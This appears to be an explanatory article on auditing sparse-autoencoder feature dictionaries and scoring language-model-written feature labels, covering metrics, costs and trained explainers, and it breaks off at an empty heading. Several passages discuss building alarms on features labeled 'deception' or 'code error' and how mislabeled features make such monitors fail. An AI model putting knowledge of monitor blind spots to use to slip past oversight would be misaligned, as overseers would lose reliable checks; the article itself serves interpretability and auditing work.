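# Auditing large sparse-autoencoder feature dictionaries and validating automated explanations of their features

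## Feature dictionaries, explanations and what an audit asks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into human-readable parts called features. One SAE holds from several thousand to tens of millions of features, and each needs a short description of its meaning, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". No team could write that many descriptions by hand, so a second language model usually writes them, and a language model often grades them too.

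An audit is a check of such a collection by someone other than its developer. Audits are needed because of the uses developers have in mind for the features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model that they connected with deception, bias, power-seeking and security holes in code. They warned against reading too much into the mere existence of these features. If an operator builds an alarm on a feature labeled "deception", but the feature actually responds to crime fiction or is inactive on half of all lies, the alarm will be faulty and the operator won't be able to tell from the label.

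### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A natural first step in interpreting a neuron, one unit of the network, is to look for what the passages that activate it most have in common, but this fails for many neurons because each is active on several unrelated subjects. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

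Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret. Most of the features they tested also did not duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of them, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If a model stores each concept as a direction, and only a few concepts matter at any one token, it can hold many more concepts than it has neurons, although the concepts interfere slightly with one another. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so its activation alone reflects a mixture of concepts.

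### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixture. Write $x$ for the activations at one token. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from these numbers:

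$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the model's activations, and the feature adds that direction in proportion to its value, $f_i(x)$. A feature is active on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. For example, a feature is active with strength 2.3 if the encoder's sum is 2.3, but is inactive and adds nothing if the sum is −0.7. Because $x$ depends on the preceding text as well as the token, a feature may be active on "bridge" in one sentence and inactive in another.

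Nothing so far keeps the number of active features small. The training objective does that. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, with weight $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations, by shrinking every feature activation and lengthening every direction to match.

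Later designs enforce sparsity differently. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models that use JumpReLU, a rule that sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalizes the number of active features instead of their strength. Another design, TopK, keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. An auditor has to know which rule applies because it determines whether a feature counts as active. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2.5, the feature with the value 2.3 is inactive. Under TopK, the same value may count as active on one token and inactive on the next, depending on the values of all the other features.

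A dictionary is the full set of features of one sparse autoencoder. An activating example is a passage on which a given feature is active. An explanation, or label, is a short text describing what a feature responds to or does. Activation frequency is the share of tokens in a stated body of text on which a feature is active. McDougall and colleagues call the learned unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model supposedly uses. The distinction is useful because a latent need not match any such concept.

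Individual features are rarely active. In Anthropic's dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. About 12 million features in the largest dictionary were active at least once in testing, so on average each of these was active at most once in 40,000 tokens. An auditor would have to run about four million tokens through the model to collect a hundred activating examples of a typical feature, and far more for a rare one.

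A dead feature is one that is never active on a test sample. Using ten million tokens, Templeton and colleagues counted about 2% dead features in their smallest dictionary and 65% in their largest. Later training methods reduced the problem, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives 7% for a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. But whether a feature counts as dead depends on the test sample. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran ten million tokens of web text through a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features were never active. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the figure fell to 5%. With 256-token passages from a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, it was 1%. The choice of text and passage length therefore affects the result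 of any audit that starts by dropping dead features.

### Measuring whether a label fits

Paulo and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it lets a reader predict, yes or no, if the feature is active in a given passage. Suppose a reader uses one explanation to make this prediction for 1,000 passages, with these invented results.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
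| Passage fits the label | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Passage does not fit | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of passages fitting the label on which the feature is active, 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of active passages that fit the label, 40 of 50, or 80%. Plain accuracy is 97%, but a label that fit no passage would still reach 95%, because most passages are inactive. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rate on active passages (80%) with the success rate on inactive ones (930 of 950, or 98%). The result is 89%, compared with 50% for a label that fits no passage.

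The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) applies when the reader gives each passage a graded score for how well it fits the explanation. It is the probability that a randomly drawn active passage scores higher than a randomly drawn inactive one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Pearson correlation compares predicted with actual activation strength and ranges from −1 to 1. Coding the table's two outcomes as 1 and 0 gives a correlation of 0.71.

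Precision depends on the proportion of active passages in the test, which matters a great deal for rare features. With 50 active and 50 inactive passages, the same reader and label would show a precision of about 97%. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. At a rate of 0.01%, a million passages would contain 100 active ones. The reader would find 80 of them, along with about 21,000 inactive passages that fit the label, so precision would fall below 0.5%. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the proportion of active passages.

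### How large the dictionaries are

Paulo and colleagues examined two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 and 131,000 features. In 2024 Anthropic trained three for Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Public dictionaries have since grown, but not to the size of Anthropic's largest. Google DeepMind (2025) released the Gemma Scope 2 set in December 2025 and named auditing AI agents among its purposes. The set covers five Gemma 3 models, and its widest dictionaries have about a million features, at four layers of each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for seven Alibaba models.

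These figures are for a single place in the model. *Qwen-Scope* has a separate dictionary of about 82,000 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. That is about 5.2 million features in total, or twice as many including the second sparsity setting.

At two minutes per feature, a short time to read a label and a handful of activating examples, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 33,333 hours, or almost 17 years, to review a million features. Anthropic's largest dictionary, with 34 million features, would take about 560 years, or 200 without the dead features. One person could read all the features in a dictionary of 16,000 in about fourteen weeks, so a full human review is possible for the smallest dictionaries, but two minutes per feature leaves no time to search for counterexamples.

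### Three audit questions

An audit can ask whether a label is true of a particular feature, and the measures above apply to that question. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for a label. They class a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. Correct predictions on unseen passages, including ones that don't activate the feature, are better evidence. The strongest support comes from near misses and counterexamples, together with proof that the label separates the feature from similar ones. The auditor also has to decide whether the label is meant to describe what activates the feature or how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate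 it have no simple description, so "reputation" is a good label only for its effect.

Correct labels cannot show whether a dictionary contains what the model represents, because labels exist only for the features that training produced. The developer chooses the number of features in the dictionary, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that this number is distinct from the unknown number of real features. Anthropic's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and their developers found concepts that the model clearly represented but the dictionary lacked. McDougall and colleagues list measuring such gaps as an open problem.

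To check a dictionary and its explanations, an outsider needs the language model, the dictionary's weights, the labels, and enough detail about the text and prompts to repeat the scoring. Google published the weights of its Gemma 3 dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse features and their explanations, lists dictionaries for many other open models. Outsiders can read what Anthropic published about its 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they cannot run new text through the model and the dictionary because they have no access to the model's weights. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a sparse autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, but does not give the number of features.

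Developers can easily conflate these questions in their reports. For example, a dictionary can have a high average label score and still have large gaps, and open weights show only that a check is possible.

### Disputes about features that affect an audit

The features being audited depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues traced a single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The label "San Francisco" might fit all eleven reasonably well without distinguishing them. Splitting also affects the percentage of labels that are correct, because a topic split into many features counts for more than a topic left whole.

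Feature absorption is the more serious problem for a label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that appeared to mark words starting with S. It identified such words with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.81. In their example prompt, it was active on nearly every S-word but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction included only a small part of the "starts with S" direction, but the feature was about five times as active as the general one usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from it.

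The training objective causes absorption. "Short" always starts with S, so it would be natural to describe it with two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter. But a single feature that carries both directions rebuilds the activations equally well at a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial case with four known features, where it appeared as soon as one feature occurred only together with another. They also found it in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. An auditor who looks only at activating examples will miss absorption, because the failures are all in passages where the feature is inactive. An inactive "deception" feature also does not prove that the model isn't representing deception.

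The usefulness of features is also in doubt. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering a model towards a chosen output language. A direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 and its sparse-autoencoder counterpart scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers. In classification, stronger baselines shrank the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover concepts nobody thought to look for. Accurate labels would then matter more, because an analyst looking for unknown concepts has no earlier answer to check a label against.

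## How a language model writes and scores explanations

The usual method for labeling features was first developed for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, and then grade the explanations.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through GPT-2 and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received some of the excerpts with the highest activations, written as a list of tokens and their activations, and replied with a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 acted as a simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token in excerpts shown without activations.

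The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If $s_t$ is the predicted activation at token $t$ and $a_t$ the real one, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages and the sums run over the tokens of all the test excerpts pooled together. Pooling is necessary because the correlation is undefined for an excerpt on which the neuron never activates. The score also ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts exactly half the true activation everywhere still gets a perfect 1.

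The choice of test excerpts strongly affects the score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, point out that neurons tend to activate rarely, so a random sample may contain too few activations to test an explanation. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes excerpts where the neuron activates most strongly with random ones. This makes the test practical, but it gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

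Even so, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew.

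One reason may be that a neuron is the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that combine many neurons, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it better. The directions they found had an average score of 0.718. This shows that the layer contains directions much easier to describe than its neurons, although a high score is unsurprising because the search optimized for it.

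OpenAI acknowledged that a short text cannot describe a highly polysemantic neuron and that the explanations leave out the neuron's effect on the output. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. A later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found the explanations far from faithful even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored highest.

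The method nevertheless carried over to sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one feature in a GPT-2 dictionary, both produced with OpenAI's prompt format. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "neuron-related terms and concepts, particularly focusing on the interactions and functions of neurons", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to neurons and their interactions". Both labels are about neurons, but only the longer one covers a passage that describes what neurons do without mentioning interactions.

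### One feature through the pipeline

Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, built an open-source pipeline for explaining millions of features. They illustrate it with a feature active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back".

The pipeline first runs ten million tokens of web text through the subject model and its sparse autoencoder, and records where each feature is active. It then picks 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each for the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. Each example appears as ordinary text with the active tokens between markers and their activation strengths listed afterwards. The pipeline prompts Llama to describe briefly what the marked text has in common, without listing alternative interpretations. For this feature, Llama's explanation was that it marks prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change,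 often a return or a reversal.

In the last step, a scorer receives this label and passages that were not given to the explainer. Using only the label, it should accept a passage containing "We needed to go back" and reject one about a baritone.

Paulo and colleagues tested several of these design choices on more than 500 features. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and showing it 60 brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made little difference. Labels written by a smaller explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, had a median score of 0.70. Labels from the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as good as Llama 70B's.

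If a feature responds to something several sentences earlier, a 32-token example may not contain the cause, and the explainer can only describe the nearby text. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to handle such features badly and left them for future work. A low score can mean that the explainer was given too little text, so an auditor should try longer passages before concluding that the feature has no clear meaning.

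### Five scores based on text

Paulo and colleagues compare simulation with four scores that take less compute. They also propose a score for a feature's effect on the model's output, which requires intervening in the model.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages in random order, then marks each passage 1 if it fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of correct answers. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, so the score equals balanced accuracy. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

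Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. In some passages the feature is active on the marked tokens, and in others it is inactive on them. An early version that EleutherAI described in July 2024 placed the false marks on random inactive tokens. Random tokens should be easy to reject, but the scorer did badly at recognizing them, and its agreement with detection came mainly from the correctly marked passages. Someone checking a fuzzing score should therefore ask for separate results on true and false marks.

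Surprisal asks whether the label makes a passage easier to predict. The scorer is a language model that assigns a probability $p$ to the passage $x$, once after reading the label $z$ and once after reading a stock description $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the label for that passage is

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

Suppose the log-probability of an activating passage rises from −86 to −80 with the label, and that of a non-activating passage falls from −89 to −90. $V$ is 6 for the first passage and −1 for the second, so it ranks the pair correctly. The surprisal score is the AUROC of $V$ over all such pairs.

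The embedding score treats the label as a search query. A small 400-million-parameter model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between the label's vector and a passage's vector measures how similar the two texts are. The score is again an AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage is more similar to the label than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

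The costs differ enormously. These are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each.

| Score | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding costs about $50. The cheaper form of simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not release. Simulation with those models therefore has to run token by token, which costs more than 30 times as much as detection.

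At these rates, scoring a dictionary of 34 million features would cost about $200,000 using detection with Llama and $6.4 million using token-by-token simulation. Using 200 passages per feature would double both costs. Writing the labels is much cheaper, at about $200 per million features, so a developer can afford to label a whole dictionary even if they test only part of it.

### How simulation and detection can disagree

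An invented feature is active on units of measurement, but only in recipes, and it is equally strong wherever it is active. The five test passages have four words each, and each word counts as one token. One explainer has proposed the label "recipes" and another has proposed "units of measurement". The last two columns show where a simulator might predict activation under each label.

| Passage | Active token | Predicted from "recipes" | Predicted from "units of measurement" |
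|---|---|---|---|
| add two cups flour | cups | flour | cups |
| stir in fifty grams | grams | stir | grams |
| one spoon of salt | spoon | salt | spoon |
| the train was late | none | none | none |
| she ran ten miles | none | none | miles |

With "recipes" as the explanation, a detection scorer accepts the first three passages and rejects the other two, which is correct for all five. The simulator predicts activation in the same three passages, but on the wrong word each time. Over the 20 pooled tokens, the correlation between its predictions and the real activations is −0.18.

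With the label "units of measurement", the simulator finds all three active tokens but wrongly adds "miles", for a correlation of 0.84. The detection scorer also accepts the passage about running, so it gets only one of the two inactive passages right, and balanced accuracy drops to 75%. "Recipes" therefore scores higher on detection and "units of measurement" scores higher on simulation, although each label contains only half of the correct description.

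The result also depends on the fifth passage. If it were another sentence like the one about the train, "units of measurement" would get the maximum on both scores despite being too broad. Non-activating passages drawn at random from a large body of text will rarely include a near miss like the fifth passage.

Paulo and colleagues found the same kinds of disagreement in real features. One feature of Gemma 2 9B activates on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match the label to the verb once it was marked, but the label was too vague for it to identify which whole passages would activate the feature.

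Another feature is active on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters. Its label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The marks in the fuzzing test already picked out a link, so the label had to supply much less information than in simulation, where the simulator had to predict which parts of the link would activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues compared how different scores ranked the same 800 explanations. The rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. Fuzzing also came closest to human ratings. They recommend using more than one score, with fuzzing to check the tokens and detection to check the contexts.

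In a dictionary of 131,000 Gemma features, the median label score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, a detection score of 0.74 means the scorer misclassified about one passage in four. Half of the labels scored between 0.63 and 0.85, so scores varied widely between features.

The scorer affects these numbers too. When Llama 8B graded the same explanations instead of Llama 70B, both medians fell to 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar fuzzing and detection scores to Llama 70B but higher simulation scores, with a median of 0.33 instead of 0.29. Scores for two dictionaries are therefore comparable only if the same scorer graded both sets of explanations.

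### Which examples the explainer reads

The examples that activate a feature most strongly often look more alike than those that activate it weakly. An explainer given only the strongest examples can miss part of what activates the feature, while one given examples from the whole range may find no common pattern.

In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given only the strongest examples of one feature described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting label covered these as well. It scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the label about buffers.

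For another feature, the strongest examples led to a better label. It described food and leftovers in detail and had a detection score of 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which could apply to almost any English sentence. That label scored 0.54, barely above guessing.

On average, labels based on examples from every part of the activation range scored slightly higher than labels based on only the strongest examples. The median fuzzing scores were 0.77 and 0.73, and the median detection scores were 0.74 and 0.72. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the weak activations. They also scored higher on embedding, at 0.70 compared with 0.68.

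A developer who writes and tests labels using only the strongest examples will not see this weakness. The label about buffers might do very well because the test would not include the passages about Buffy. To interpret a published score, an auditor needs to know which parts of the activation range the explainer's examples and the test passages came from.

The explainer can also write a label that is too broad or too narrow from the same examples. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every active case but also many inactive ones, while "stop after don't" covers only active cases but misses those after "won't". Simulation may not penalize the broad label much, because a simulator that marks every "stop" will still find all the activations.

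### Explainers trained on features

The methods described so far use a general-purpose language model and change only its prompt. Two methods from 2026 instead train the explainer for the task. They give it no activating examples, only the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, which is the vector that the feature adds to the model's activations.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start from the instruction-tuned version of the subject model, whose activations have the same number of dimensions as the feature's direction. A fixed prompt contains a placeholder token. At an early layer, they add the direction to the placeholder's activations $h$, scaled so that both have the same length:

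$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\, d_i$$

The later layers process the altered activations, and the model writes an explanation.

An untrained model does this badly, so He and colleagues first train it to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia for 10,000 to 40,000 features. They then have it write six candidate labels for each of several thousand other features. A second language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's strongest activation in those texts. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer the best candidate over a plausible but lower-scoring one. They repeat the process once with candidates from the improved explainer.

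They tested SAEExplainer on 300 new features in each of six layers, two from each of three subject models. Their main measure was generative accuracy. A language model writes ten sentences from a feature's label, and the score is the share of those sentences that bring the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. In one Gemma 2 9B layer, SAEExplainer scored 46.1%, compared with 21.0% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 38.9% for GPT-5's labels and 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It scored highest in all six layers, beating the best alternative by 2.7 to 9.3 points.

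For one feature, Neuronpedia's default label described web development and programming instructions, and the sample text written from that label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

However, the main measure is very close to the training reward. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but both reward a label for producing text that activates the feature, and neither penalizes it for leaving something out. The label "Stop after don't" could get a perfect score even though it omits "won't", because every sentence written from it would activate the feature. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but a score for the feature's effect on output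 fell. They suspect that selecting for strong activation makes the labels narrower.

Other evidence suggests that the gain is real but smaller than the main measure implies. Three people used the labels to pick which of two texts activated each feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. The size of SAEExplainer's lead over GPT-5 is less certain. For one Llama layer, the main results list GPT-5's generative accuracy as 54.5%, but the significance test uses 52.5%, so the lead is either 3.9 or 5.9 points.

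In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also inserted the decoder direction into a language model, but they trained the model only on existing labels. For each dictionary, they used a Qwen model to remove Neuronpedia labels that were vague or did not match the feature's activating examples. They then trained Gemma 3 models on 12,000 to 48,000 of the remaining labels, updating only the layers after the point where they inserted the direction.

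A new label counts as a success if the same Qwen model judges that it matches Neuronpedia's existing label. The best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, matched the existing labels for 52.3% of 1,000 unseen features that met the filter's training standard. On two test sets with a stricter standard, agreement was 56.1% for features from the whole dictionary and 80.5% for features near its beginning, where the training method tends to place the most important ones. Before training, the same Gemma model's agreement was below 3% in each set. Agreement was much lower for later layers, at about 25% in the first two sets for layer 53.

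Agreement is a weak test of accuracy, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The Qwen model treats two labels as matching if one is a broader or narrower version of the other, so "the word stop" would match "stop after don't". A new label can also fail even though it is better than the old one, or pass even though it repeats the old one's mistake.

The existing labels are often wrong. Before building their filter, Meng and colleagues manually examined 200 random features from one Gemma 3 27B dictionary. For 155 of them, the strongest activating examples did not share a clear enough pattern. They judged 23 of the other 45 labels accurate and 22 inaccurate, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. This is one team's judgment of one dictionary, and features whose top examples share no clear pattern may still have an effect that is easy to describe. But the reported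 agreement applies only to features that passed the filter. The trained model will also write fluent labels for features that failed it, and the agreement figures don't measure the quality of those labels.

Once trained, the model can label features quickly because it doesn't need to search millions of tokens for each one. Meng and colleagues applied it unchanged to a second dictionary for the same layer, with about 65,000 features, and agreement ranged from 56.5% to 65.9% across the three test sets.

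Neither method gives the explainer the encoder's weights or the activation threshold, which determine when the feature is active. SAEExplainer accounts for them indirectly because its training reward is based on measured activations, while SAEVerbalizer learns only from the old labels. Labels from either method must still be tested on real text, including passages where the feature is inactive, so the resource-intensive part of the older pipeline remains.

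## What makes an explanation accurate

Before testing a label on real text, an auditor has to decide what the label means. The label "earthquakes" could mean that a feature is active only on passages about earthquakes, that it is active on all such passages, or that the label fits this feature better than it fits similar ones. A label can be accurate in one of these senses and inaccurate in the others. All three concern when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output.

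A feature's label can be used to predict where the feature is active. The label's recall is 100% if the feature is active only on passages that fit the label, and its precision is 100% if the feature is active on all such passages. The terms swap when someone uses the feature as an alarm for a subject, because the feature is then the predictor. Activations on unrelated text lower the label's recall, but they are false positives for the alarm and lower its precision.

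Discrimination is how well a label separates its feature from similar ones. A test for two features, A and B, uses one passage that activates only A and one that activates only B. A reader then uses A's label to pick out A's passage. If both passages fit the label equally well, the reader has to guess and will be right half the time.

Suppose feature A is active on 1,000 passages in a large collection, 950 about earthquakes on land and 50 about earthquakes under the sea. Feature B is active on the same 950 passages and on 50 about landslides. The collection has no other passages about earthquakes or landslides. Four possible labels for A would have these results.

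| Label for A | Passages that fit | Recall | Precision | Discrimination from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural disasters | 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| earthquakes and landslides | 1,050 | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| earthquakes under the sea | 50 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| earthquakes | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The label "earthquakes and landslides" would do very well in a detection test, because a random sample of inactive passages would almost never include one of the 50 about landslides, but it cannot distinguish A from B. The label "earthquakes under the sea" separates the two features perfectly but misses 95% of A's activations. Only a label with perfect precision and recall is certain to separate A from every feature with a different activation pattern. Real labels are imperfect, and even a small error can involve exactly the passages on which two similar features differ.

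### Precision in ordinary text

One formula gives a label's precision on both a balanced test and natural text. If a share $\pi$ of passages activate the feature, and the label fits a share $r$ of these and a share $q$ of the rest, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a feature is active in one of every 10,000 passages of natural text, and its label fits 90% of the active passages and wrongly fits 1% of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, where $\pi$ is 0.5, the label's precision is about 99%. In natural text, where $\pi$ is 0.0001, its precision is about 0.9%, because in a million passages the label fits 90 active ones and 9,999 inactive ones.

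A label with a precision of 0.9% still carries information, because a passage that fits it is about 89 times as likely to activate the feature as a random passage. But someone who uses the label to predict that the feature is active on a matching passage will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the label could wrongly fit only about one in 11,000 inactive passages. A test with 100 inactive passages can't confirm such a low rate. Even a label that wrongly fits 1% of inactive passages would fit none of the 100 in more than a third of such tests.

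EleutherAI recognized this weakness in 2024, warning that random counterexamples provide little information about precision, especially for rarer and more specific features. It also had a language model write ten sentences from each of 300 labels for a GPT-2 dictionary. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that these labels might omit necessary context, although the model may also have written unsuitable sentences.

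### Labels taken from the strongest activations

Templeton and colleagues named one feature in their largest dictionary "Golden Gate Bridge" because its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge. Weaker activations include related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. To test the name, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched it for about 1,000 activations, and the text with strong activations always matched well. They picked this feature and three others for their straightforward meanings, not as a representative sample.

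An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes few of that feature's activations. Claude rated the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge, and the critic estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label describes fewer than 10% of activations well. If that estimate is correct, the label's recall is below 10%, although nobody disputes what the strongest activations are about.

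One commenter replied that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones changes the model's predictions less. Suppose a feature has 10 activations of strength 10, all about the bridge, and 90 of strength 1, all about other things. Recall is 10% if every activation counts equally, but 53% if activations are weighted by strength. The commenter agreed that weak activations still matter, because the model may use them in other computations.

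The critic suggested treating the feature as active only above about half its maximum activation. "Golden Gate Bridge" might then be an accurate label, as long as the threshold is stated with it. A threshold has drawbacks in an alarm, such as the critique's example of shutting down an AI system when a "code error" feature is active too often. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, while a high one would miss some real errors.

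Claude's ratings also don't test the label's precision, because they cover only text on which the feature was active. A test proposed in the critique is to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and record the feature's activation at each occurrence. If the feature were often inactive on the phrase, the label would be too broad as well as incomplete.

The strongest examples also depend on where the text comes from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. In text from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. In novels, they described someone taking an object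 out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A label based on only one of these collections would have been clear but misleading.

Two annotators looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in BERT. Both found a common pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random sets of ten sentences. Across four collections of sentences, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Randomly chosen directions in BERT's activations showed patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning.

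Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but they will differ between collections.

Their figures may not carry over to sparse autoencoders. They ranked every sentence by its activation, so each neuron had ten top-ranked sentences in each collection, whereas a sparse feature can be inactive on an entire collection. But labels based on examples from a single source carry the same risk, and testing them on passages from that source will not reveal it. An auditor should therefore test labels on at least one collection that the explainer did not draw examples from.

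### Testing labels on near misses

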